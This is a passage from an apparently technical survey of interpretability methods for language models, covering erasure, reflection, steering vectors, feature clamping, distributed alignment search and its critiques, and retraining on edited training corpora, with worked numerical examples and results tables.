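| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
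| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the start of a phrase more easily than grammatical relations, but erasing information about phrase starts didn't harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues conclude that how well a probe decodes a property doesn't indicate how much the model uses it.

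The phrase boundaries support this conclusion better than the correlation does. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and the correlation depends heavily on one of them, grammatical relations. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase that property, and removing 738 random directions was almost as destructive. If the loss from removing random directions is subtracted from the loss from erasing each property, grammatical relations drop from the largest effect to the fourth largest, and the rank correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.6. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties because the number of removed directions differs so much. LEACE would need to remove at most 40 directions for the 41 grammatical relations, so the comparison with random directions would be far more informative.

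Elazar and colleagues used a second control to test whether INLP had removed more than the intended property. They gave the model the correct label as an extra input and retrained the final prediction step. Accuracy rose from 62% to 97% for the 12 parts of speech, so the missing label could account for the earlier drop. It reached only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that INLP had also removed other information.

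A further experiment hid the word and had BERT infer it from the context. Erasing the directions for the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 55%. The loss was small for nouns (43% to 34%) but large for determiners such as "the" (82% to 17%). In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final". These words are the wrong part of speech, which is good evidence that BERT had used part of speech to make its predictions.

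Later layers can rebuild a property that was erased from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on subsequent layers recovered most of it. So if erasing a property at one layer has a small effect, later layers may have rebuilt it from nonlinear traces or from other positions.

### Reflecting a representation

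Erasure shows what happens without a property. Reflection gives the property its opposite value, so a researcher can predict which error the model should make. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, developed a method called AlterRep for this and tested it on sentences like

The skater the officers love [is/are] happy.

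The verb must agree with "skater" because the verb lies outside the relative clause "the officers love". If BERT uses the clause boundary, an edit that makes the model represent the verb as inside the clause should raise the probability of "are".

They used INLP to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside. For each direction w, they set the activation's coordinate to

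+α |w·h| to represent "inside", or −α |w·h| to represent "outside"

and left the rest of the vector unchanged. With α = 1, a coordinate that already has the desired sign keeps its value, while the others are reflected. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which would turn the (3, 1) of the earlier example into (−12, 1). This is a much stronger edit than a plain reflection, although they report similar trends for other values of α.

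The "inside" edit raised BERT's probability of choosing the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest increase in layer 7 of 12. The "outside" edit lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but it started at only 8%. On sentences that BERT originally got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered it by up to 16 points.

Three facts make it unlikely that the edit merely disturbed the network or directly changed the noun's number. Neither version of the edit had a significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. In BERT-base, edits in ten random subspaces caused only small changes, and these didn't follow the predicted pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues also learned the directions from past-tense sentences, whose verbs have the same form in the singular and the plural.

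Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less well, which suggests that BERT's representation of the clause boundary is partly shared across types. Probes could decode the boundary in every layer, but the edits had the predicted effect only in the middle layers. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution about the other layers because a linear edit may not change information that the network uses nonlinearly.

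### Adding a steering vector

Researchers often want to control a behaviour as well as explain it, and the usual method is to add a vector. To compute this steering vector, they run the model on examples with and without a concept, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

v = average with the concept − average without it

Suppose the activations are (4, 1) and (6, 3) on inputs with the concept, and (1, 2) and (3, 2) on inputs without it. The averages are (5, 2) and (2, 2), and their difference is (3, 0). Scaling this difference to length 1 gives the direction v = (1, 0). During generation, the researcher adds αv to the activations at every token, where α is a number that sets the size of the change.

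The difference between the average activations of two groups of examples reflects everything that separates the groups. In *AxBench*, a comparison of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contained the concept, and the model under study wrote the others. The resulting vector could therefore also capture differences between the two models' writing.

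A dose-response curve shows how the output changes as α increases. In AxBench, larger doses made every method's responses less relevant to the instruction. The concept became more prominent as the dose rose at the later of the two layers tested, but at the earlier layer it became less prominent again past a certain dose. Testing a vector at only one dose could therefore make it look ineffective, useful or destructive, depending on the dose chosen. A smooth change within the activation's normal range is better evidence about ordinary processing than an effect that appears only far outside that range.

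If adding a large multiple of a steering vector produces a behaviour, the vector's direction can cause that behaviour, but the model may not ordinarily use it. Suppose the model relies on a unit vector u, and the steering vector v is a unit vector whose dot product with u is only 0.1. Adding 30v moves the activation 3 units along u, which may be enough to cause the behaviour. But if the original activation lies along u, erasing v leaves 99% of its extent in that direction, so the erasure does almost nothing. To support a claim about ordinary use, a researcher should check that erasing the direction weakens the behaviour and that adding random vectors of the same size doesn't produce it.

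### How well steering works

AxBench tested steering on 500 concepts in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives 0. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each method and concept on half the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

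They also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The detection score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (training one direction to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
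| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen for its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing a feature by its detection score greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. These results extend the finding of amnesic probing, since a direction useful for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing it.

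Sparse-autoencoder features performed worse than many researchers had hoped, but their labels may be partly responsible. AxBench took the labels from automatic descriptions, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge often missed broader concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, and kept the best matches. On several of the site's forums, these features steered the 9-billion-parameter model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting.

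Better labels probably explain some of the improvement. But prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the concepts they describe may have been easier. The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's own set of concepts and the features were scored on a selected set. Jørgensen and Hansen recommend feature steering mainly for research and call it "controlled damage" to the model.

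### Changing features and testing graphs

A sparse autoencoder's sum of features leaves an error, the part of the activation that it can't reconstruct. To clamp a feature, a researcher sets its activation a to a chosen value α, adds up the features again, and restores the error. The result is the same as

h + (α − a)d

where d is the feature's direction. Clamping is therefore an addition whose size depends on the input. Setting a feature to zero also differs from erasing its direction. If h is (3, 1), d is (1, 0) and a is 2, clamping to zero gives (1, 1), while erasing d gives (0, 1). The autoencoder attributes the remaining 1 to other features or to its error.

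In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) used a graded version of this edit on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They multiplied a feature's activation by 1 + m, with m between −1 and 1, so they could set it anywhere from zero to double its original value. One medical model misclassified a picture of a melanoma after someone overlaid the word "regular" on it. The feature that contributed most to the error responded to text, and setting it to zero restored the correct diagnosis. This shows that the feature mattered for that image, but removing it from every image could cause other errors.

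Researchers also change features to test attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt affect one another and the answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers built such graphs from a replacement model, in which readable features replaced the original model's MLPs. Each graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may reach the same answer in a different way. To test a graph, the researchers inhibited or boosted features in the original model and checked whether later features and the answer changed as the graph predicted.

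In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The predicted change supports that step of the graph but doesn't show that the graph includes every route to the answer. Boosting a feature very strongly would raise the same doubt as adding a large multiple of a steering vector.

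### Swapping concepts the model could name

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports interventions on directions tied to single words. The researchers computed how a small change in a layer's activation would affect the model's later outputs, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a direction, called a J-lens vector, for every token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's vector to the activation makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

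The researchers could add or erase these vectors, but their main edit swapped two of them. The swap measures how much of each vector the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the swap turns (3, 1) into (1, 3). The amounts come from the activation itself, whereas in a large addition the researchers choose how much to add.

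Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". After researchers swapped "spider" and "ant" in its activations, it answered "6", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this one, similar swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

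The vector for "spider" might also contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap could change the answer without affecting the reasoning. The researchers tested this by swapping either the animals or the answers in different ranges of layers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

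They also checked whether other directions for the same concept would work equally well. For 90 prompts they computed a vector for the middle step from average activations, without using the J-lens. They then split it into a J-lens part, which combined at most 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the J-lens part at its original value. The remainder therefore accounted for most of the variance but had little effect on the answer except through the J-lens part.

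In one experiment, researchers showed a model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" with "French" in its activations while it processed a question about the passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The swap affected only the first task, even though the word "Spanish" was about equally easy to detect in both. The experiment used just eight passages, though the contrast was large.

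J-lens vectors can change which concept a model names partly because the researchers defined them by their effect on the output. The results on unstated steps and on continued text are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee them. The swaps often failed in a broader test, where one exchange, such as "France" for "China", had to change the answers to several different questions. They succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the intervention. Failures were most common when the original concept had only a weak J-lens component, as with small numbers.

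A standard J-lens vector also represents only single-token words. An intermediate result in an algorithm, such as the sum a + b in the earlier example, may not correspond to any single word and may occupy several directions. Before editing such a result, a researcher has to find which part of the activation represents it.

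## Learning which part of the state to replace

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find which part of the network's state to replace. The researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable, then chooses a layer, a token and the number of dimensions to search for. DAS searches the activation there for directions that represent the variable. If it succeeds, replacing the activation's values along those directions with values from another run changes the network's output in the same way that replacing the variable changes the algorithm's output.

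### What is trained and what stays frozen

Let h_b and h_s be the activations of the base and source runs at the chosen place. DAS replaces h_b with

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where P is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. Multiplying the difference by Pᵀ measures how far it extends along each direction, and multiplying by P turns these amounts back into a vector. The new activation has the source's values along the k directions and the base's values along all others. If k equals the full number of dimensions, this is ordinary activation patching.

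To train P, the researcher draws pairs of inputs and makes the swap in the algorithm to get the answer the network should produce. The network then processes the base input with the patched activation. The loss is usually cross-entropy, or −log of the probability the network gives the desired answer. Gradient descent changes only P, not the network's weights or the algorithm. The score is again interchange intervention accuracy.

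Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method with a small network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from inputs of 0 and 1. Its two neurons are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping x₁ in the algorithm gives "true". Copying the neuron h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". But x₁ moves the activation along the direction (0.94, 0.34). A swap along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum of 1.88 exceeds the threshold.

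In the main experiment, a network received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The hypothesis was that the network first checks each pair and then compares the two results. DAS found separate subspaces for the two checks in the first layer, with 100% accuracy on the training pairs. A search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance.

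A perfect score did not show what the subspace contained, so Geiger and colleagues trained a second set of directions inside the first to test whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" merely stored the first object. The score was 51%, so the subspace was not merely storing that object. A BERT model that judged whether one sentence implies another gave the opposite result. DAS reached 100% for the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal", but the subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT had stored the two words there, and a later layer could work out the relation between them.

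Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks. DAS couldn't raise the score in small networks, which they take as evidence that it does not construct new behaviour out of random structure. But the score did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. With enough dimensions to search, DAS can evidently find directions that produce the desired answers even in an untrained network.

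### A dormant pathway

Even in a trained network, a swap can produce the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that takes a number x, computes the activations (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. They call h₁ disconnected because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is zero for every input, so only h₃ carries x to the output.

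The researcher can also swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected neuron h₁ and the dormant neuron h₂. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and the swap produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had replaced h₃, although h₃ has not changed. Because the two inputs differ in h₁, the swap changes h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces.

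Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient. The layer 8 MLP lies between the heads that transmit the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use that information. Earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in its hidden activations so that swapping the component along that direction between prompts with the names in opposite order would make the model prefer the wrong name.

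The matrix applied to these activations turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into the part that this matrix maps to zero and the remainder, then patched along each.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
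| Part with an effect on later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Part without one | 0% | 0.0% |

Copying the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying only one direction of it removed almost half of that confidence. As in the toy network, most of the direction's effect depended on a part that has no effect by itself. The test used new names and sentence templates, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain this. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

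They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along learned directions could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They also showed that some edits to a model's weights are nearly equivalent to changes along one direction. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

### The reply

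Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test of removing the ineffective part would also reject h₃, the neuron that carries the signal in the toy network. The output depends only on how far the activation extends along (0, 2, 1). The part of h₃ in that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and using this shortened vector for the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5.

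The loss comes from the vector's length, since the same vector gives 5 when it is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But their objection still holds, because the misleading direction also gives 5 when its effective part has length 1. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for h₃. In this network, the test can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling.

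Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% accuracy in the table as a failure to find any relevant structure. GPT-2 solves 91.6% of these examples, and their own studies of other tasks routinely find much higher accuracies, such as around 85% for the Alpaca model on a simple reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference is the better measure, because several components contribute to the answer and one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. The low accuracy is a good reason to doubt that the direction represents name order well, but it doesn't explain why one direction had a large effect when the whole MLP had none.

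The two groups still disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard such effects as ordinary facts about the geometry of representations, because activations normally vary along directions that the next matrix maps to zero. They would treat a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. That is reasonable when studying what a network can be made to do, but Makelov and colleagues have the stronger case about how it produces its ordinary answers, since h₂ plays no part in any ordinary run. The two sides may be closer than their titles suggest, since Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and write the reply, also co-authored the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

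### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

DAS only rotates the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function as the alignment map. The researcher uses the map to convert the activation into new coordinates, makes the swap there and converts the result back. With a nonlinear map, a researcher could find variables that no set of directions represents.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this freedom makes the method uninformative, because unrestricted maps let any network fit any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that every possible output has an activation that produces it. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from their activations, computes the algorithm's output, and returns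 an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map itself then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, nonlinear maps reached over 80% in untrained networks, and the first layer no longer had an advantage. On the recipient task, they reached 100% in language models with random weights. The maps also fitted the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't solve the task.

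The theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to rotations, but that restriction assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence of exceptions, and they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. They also found that simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect score as training progressed, so a map's simplicity may provide information that the score doesn't. Researchers can at least fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network to see how much of the score requires training.

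### Activations that no input produces

In the toy network, the activation (3, 2, 1) is off-distribution because every ordinary activation has the form (x, 0, x). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping individual coordinates will eventually produce off-distribution activations for almost any natural distribution.

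Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. If the activations instead filled a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, every such combination would stay inside it.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods: patching along a difference of averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than the baseline, a comparison of the natural distribution with itself. This difference doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, since a change to an activation h can leave later computation unaffected. If the change δ satisfies Wδ = 0 for the next weight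 matrix W, then W(h + δ) = Wh, and everything computed from that product stays the same.

They call a change pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that happens to give the predicted answer, or if it alters behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a change is harmful depends on the claim being tested. For example, if two changes to a middle layer cancel before the output, they are harmless for a claim about the output but misleading for one about the layers in between.

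As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a counterfactual latent loss to the training objective to keep patched activations closer to natural ones. In an experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, the loss reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. A second version, which acts only on the dimensions that carry the variable, improved performance on unfamiliar inputs in small synthetic tasks. They present the loss as a first step. It reduces all divergence, including the harmless kind, and an activation close to the natural ones could still affect the output through an unusual pathway.

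### Why a part can exceed the whole

Copying only the part of an activation that lies along a learned direction often changes the output more than copying the entire activation, which includes that part. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that simple geometry can produce this larger effect. Researchers have often taken it as a sign that the method isolated the concept more cleanly.

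Suppose replacing the base state with the source state changes the state by Δ = (2, 1), and the output's gradient with respect to the state is w = (2, −1), so the output rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first coordinate and falls by 1 for each unit increase in the second.

| Part replaced | Change in the state | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (2, 1) | 2·2 − 1·1 = 3 |
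| First axis | (2, 0) | 2·2 = 4 |
| Second axis | (0, 1) | −1·1 = −1 |

Replacing the first axis alone has a larger effect than replacing the whole state because it leaves out the part that moves the output in the opposite direction. Both coordinates have changed in the source run, so the state's total contribution is 3. The effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole if the output is linear in the state, and approximately do so otherwise. A part therefore has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remainder has a negative effect.

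For a single direction d of length 1, the effect is (w·d)(d·Δ). Its largest possible value is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)

which occurs when d lies halfway between w and Δ. In the example, both vectors have length √5, so the maximum is ½(3 + 5) = 4, and the first axis is the halfway direction. The direction of Δ itself gives 3, the same as the whole. If w and Δ are at right angles, the whole has no effect, but the halfway direction still has one. Makelov and colleagues' illusion takes this form.

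Cross-entropy favours the upper end of this range because it keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even beyond the probability that the network gives that answer on the source input.

### What changing the objective did

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first used the readout, which is the last layer's state at the last token. Copying the whole state there has exactly the total effect, T, which they measure as a change in the logit difference.

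The effect of a direction trained with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. When only the objective was changed, to the squared distance between the direction's effect and T, training from the same starting points gave a median effect within 3% of T.

The angle between the gradient and the average change in the state predicted the largest possible effect before training, with median errors between 2.1% and 5.6% per model. These errors are for tasks with two possible answers and exclude one model that limits its final logits. At the median angle of 79.7°, the formula above gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole effect.

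Another possible explanation is that the inputs differ in a second feature that works against the first. In CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the sentences in some pairs differ in both a noun and its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz made new pairs that differed only in number, and the learned directions still exceeded T.

At places inside the network, copying the whole state usually has less effect than T, because other positions still carry information about the base input. DAS is therefore compared there with whole-state patching at the same place. In the six smallest models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS increased the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with another part of the sentence. Most of these increases were small, with a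 median of 4% of T.

Much of the excess came from changes in attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their values in the base run, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. A learned direction can make a later head attend more to the patched position, even when the ordinary difference between the two inputs would not.

With T as the target, switching from cross-entropy to squared error reduced the median excess only slightly, from 0.11T to 0.09T, because most places contribute less than T. When the target was instead the effect of patching the whole state at each place, the learned effects came close to that target. The excess therefore depends on the target the researcher chooses, and squared error does not prevent it when the target is too high.

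These results change how to read CausalGym's ranking of methods. In the published scores, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. However, the benchmark's code had swapped the base and source token positions, which affected 19 tasks. After Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the error, linear probes and differences of averages scored close to whole-state patching on these tasks, and DAS still scored above it.

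CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. On selectivity, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models. DAS's high raw scores are therefore weak evidence that it locates linguistic features better than the other methods.

### Checking a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

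1. Copy the whole state at the same place and measure the effect, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Use the combination that gives the place the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses this place.

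They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs and no further training. The table shows some results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished", where the swap should reverse the model's verdict. It gives all effects in units of T.

| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Learned effect with attention frozen |
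|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The reference ranks "sweet" in layer 8 as more important than "cherished" in layer 10, while the learned effects alone suggest the opposite. Almost all of the effect at "cherished" depends on changed attention, but the excess at the readout is purely geometric because no attention follows it.

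The check measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss a wrong direction whose effect is the right size. For example, in Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the misleading direction and the whole state both change the output from 1 to 5, so the ratio is one. The reference can also be too low if the network produces an effect only through three or more parts of the sentence together. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only base models, and most of their measurements inside the network came from models with up to 1 billion parameters.

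### What a learned subspace supports

Makelov and colleagues trained a second direction in GPT-2 small, in the residual stream after layer 8 at the last token. Swapping along this direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's average preference. Copying the whole residual stream there lowered it by 123.6%, so the network itself transmits a large effect through this location. Removing the part of the direction that the name movers can't use still left a reduction of 127.5%, so most of the effect didn't depend on that part.

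Evidence that didn't come from the training objective supports the same conclusion. The learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads known to transmit the position information also write to the learned direction.

Together, these results support the claim that, when GPT-2 small processes sentences of this kind normally, it carries the order of the names largely along this direction, and the name movers use it to choose a name. The direction's 17-point advantage over the whole state does not strengthen that claim. The results also do not show that the direction is exactly right, or that the model uses it the same way in other kinds of text.

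It also doesn't single out one algorithm. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that several algorithms can fit the same network, and the BERT experiment showed that a subspace can appear to encode a relation while storing only the related words. Further swaps can distinguish between such hypotheses if the hypotheses predict different outputs. Swaps can't explain why the network learned to represent name order in this way, because they leave its weights unchanged. To find out why, researchers have to change the training data and retrain the network.

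## Editing a training corpus and retraining the model

To test whether a property of the training corpus causes a behaviour, a researcher can change that property, retrain the model, and compare it with a model trained on the original corpus. The property is usually a training-data statistic, something a program can count, such as how often a verb occurs in the plural or how many documents mention both "Paris" and "France". In an unedited corpus, a city's fame can confound such counts, but an edit removes the mentions without changing how famous the city is.

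### Holding the rest of training fixed

As in the two-weight network, the same corpus can produce different weights from different starting points. A researcher who edits the corpus and also changes the starting weights can't tell which change caused a difference in the results. Both runs should therefore use the same random seed, which sets the initial weights, and the same document order. If training resumes partway, both runs should also start with the same optimiser state, a record of recent gradients that influences the size of the next steps.

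Even identical runs can give different results. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeated a stretch of training with the same starting state and the same data in the same order, and the models still differed. They blame the way training divides the work among several processors. They therefore trained three or five times on the edited data and as often on the original data, and compared the averages:

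effect = average score after retraining on edited data − average score after retraining on original data

The original model's score can't replace the score of a model retrained on unchanged data. Nadkarni and colleagues chose test questions that the original model answered correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100%. When they retrained on unchanged data, accuracy on three sets of these questions was 78% to 90%. If they had used the original model as the baseline, they would have attributed 10 to 22 points of noise to the edit.

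The amount of computation needed depends on how much training the researcher repeats. In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, Leong and Linzen (2024) trained models with 117 million parameters from scratch. Each model took two days to train, and one experiment needed 60. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided most of the computation of a full run by restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through training, and repeating only a short stretch. This is possible only if the developer has released the checkpoints, the optimiser states and the data in their original order. Because the checkpoint has already learned from the earlier data, the experiment measures only what the repeated stretch added.

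### Early experiments

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) studied how BERT learns to choose between verb forms such as "add" and "adds". They first looked for correlations between BERT's errors and how often each form appeared in the training corpus. On grammatical but nonsensical sentences, BERT chose wrongly 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as frequent as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the ratio was reversed. But a form that is more frequent than its competitor is usually also frequent in absolute terms, so the correlation didn't show which kind of frequency mattered.

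To separate the effect of a verb form's own frequency from that of its competing form, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs from their Wikipedia corpus, then put back a chosen number for each form. In one experiment, they made the singular and plural of each verb equally frequent and trained a new BERT at each of nine frequencies, from 1 to 10,000 occurrences per form. Errors fell steadily as the frequency rose. In another, they held one form at 100 or 1,000 occurrences and varied the other between 1 and 10,000. BERT made more errors on the form held constant as the competing form became more frequent, so both frequencies affect which form it chooses.

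The edits changed the size of the corpus by less than 1%, and BERT's general accuracy at predicting hidden words was nearly the same when the verbs were most frequent (59.96%) as when they were rarest (59.91%). The change in corpus size is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results.

Wei and colleagues also used probes to find out why BERT made these errors. When a verb form was rare, the probe often failed to identify it as singular or plural from BERT's activations, which would account for most of the errors. When a form merely had a frequent competitor, the probe's accuracy didn't drop, yet BERT still gave the common form a higher probability. In that case, BERT's activations contained the information about number, but it affected the predictions too weakly or not at all.

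Nadkarni and colleagues describe two experiments from 2023 that differ greatly in scale. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether a model answers factual questions because the relevant terms occur together in documents. For a subset of questions, they removed every document in which a question's terms occurred together, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a new model from scratch. Biderman and colleagues made a much smaller edit to the data for Pythia, a family of open language models. They swapped masculine and feminine pronouns late in training, which reduced gender bias.

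### Rewriting a stretch of training

Nadkarni and colleagues turned such experiments into a general procedure in October 2025. They used OLMo 2, an open language model, in versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The procedure has three stages:

1. Select the test items on which the model shows the behaviour, and the stretch of training just before it appeared.
2. Find the documents in that stretch that match the items.
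3. Modify those documents, retrain from the checkpoint before the stretch, and test the items again.

Nadkarni and colleagues' first study concerned facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens", which consist of a subject (Greece), a relation and an object (Athens). The model had to rank the right object above the other candidates. A fact counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got it right, provided the model also got it right at every later checkpoint up to a much later one. This rule excludes most lucky guesses. The models learned most of their facts early, so the researchers edited early stretches of the training data, covering 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

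To suppress learning of a target fact, they replaced either every document that contained both its subject and its object, or every document that contained at least one of them. The replacements were unrelated documents from the next stretch of training, and more than 96% of them had exactly as many tokens as the documents they replaced. Each table cell gives the share of documents replaced, then the share of tokens.

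| Model and training steps | Documents with both names | Documents with either name |
|---|---|---|
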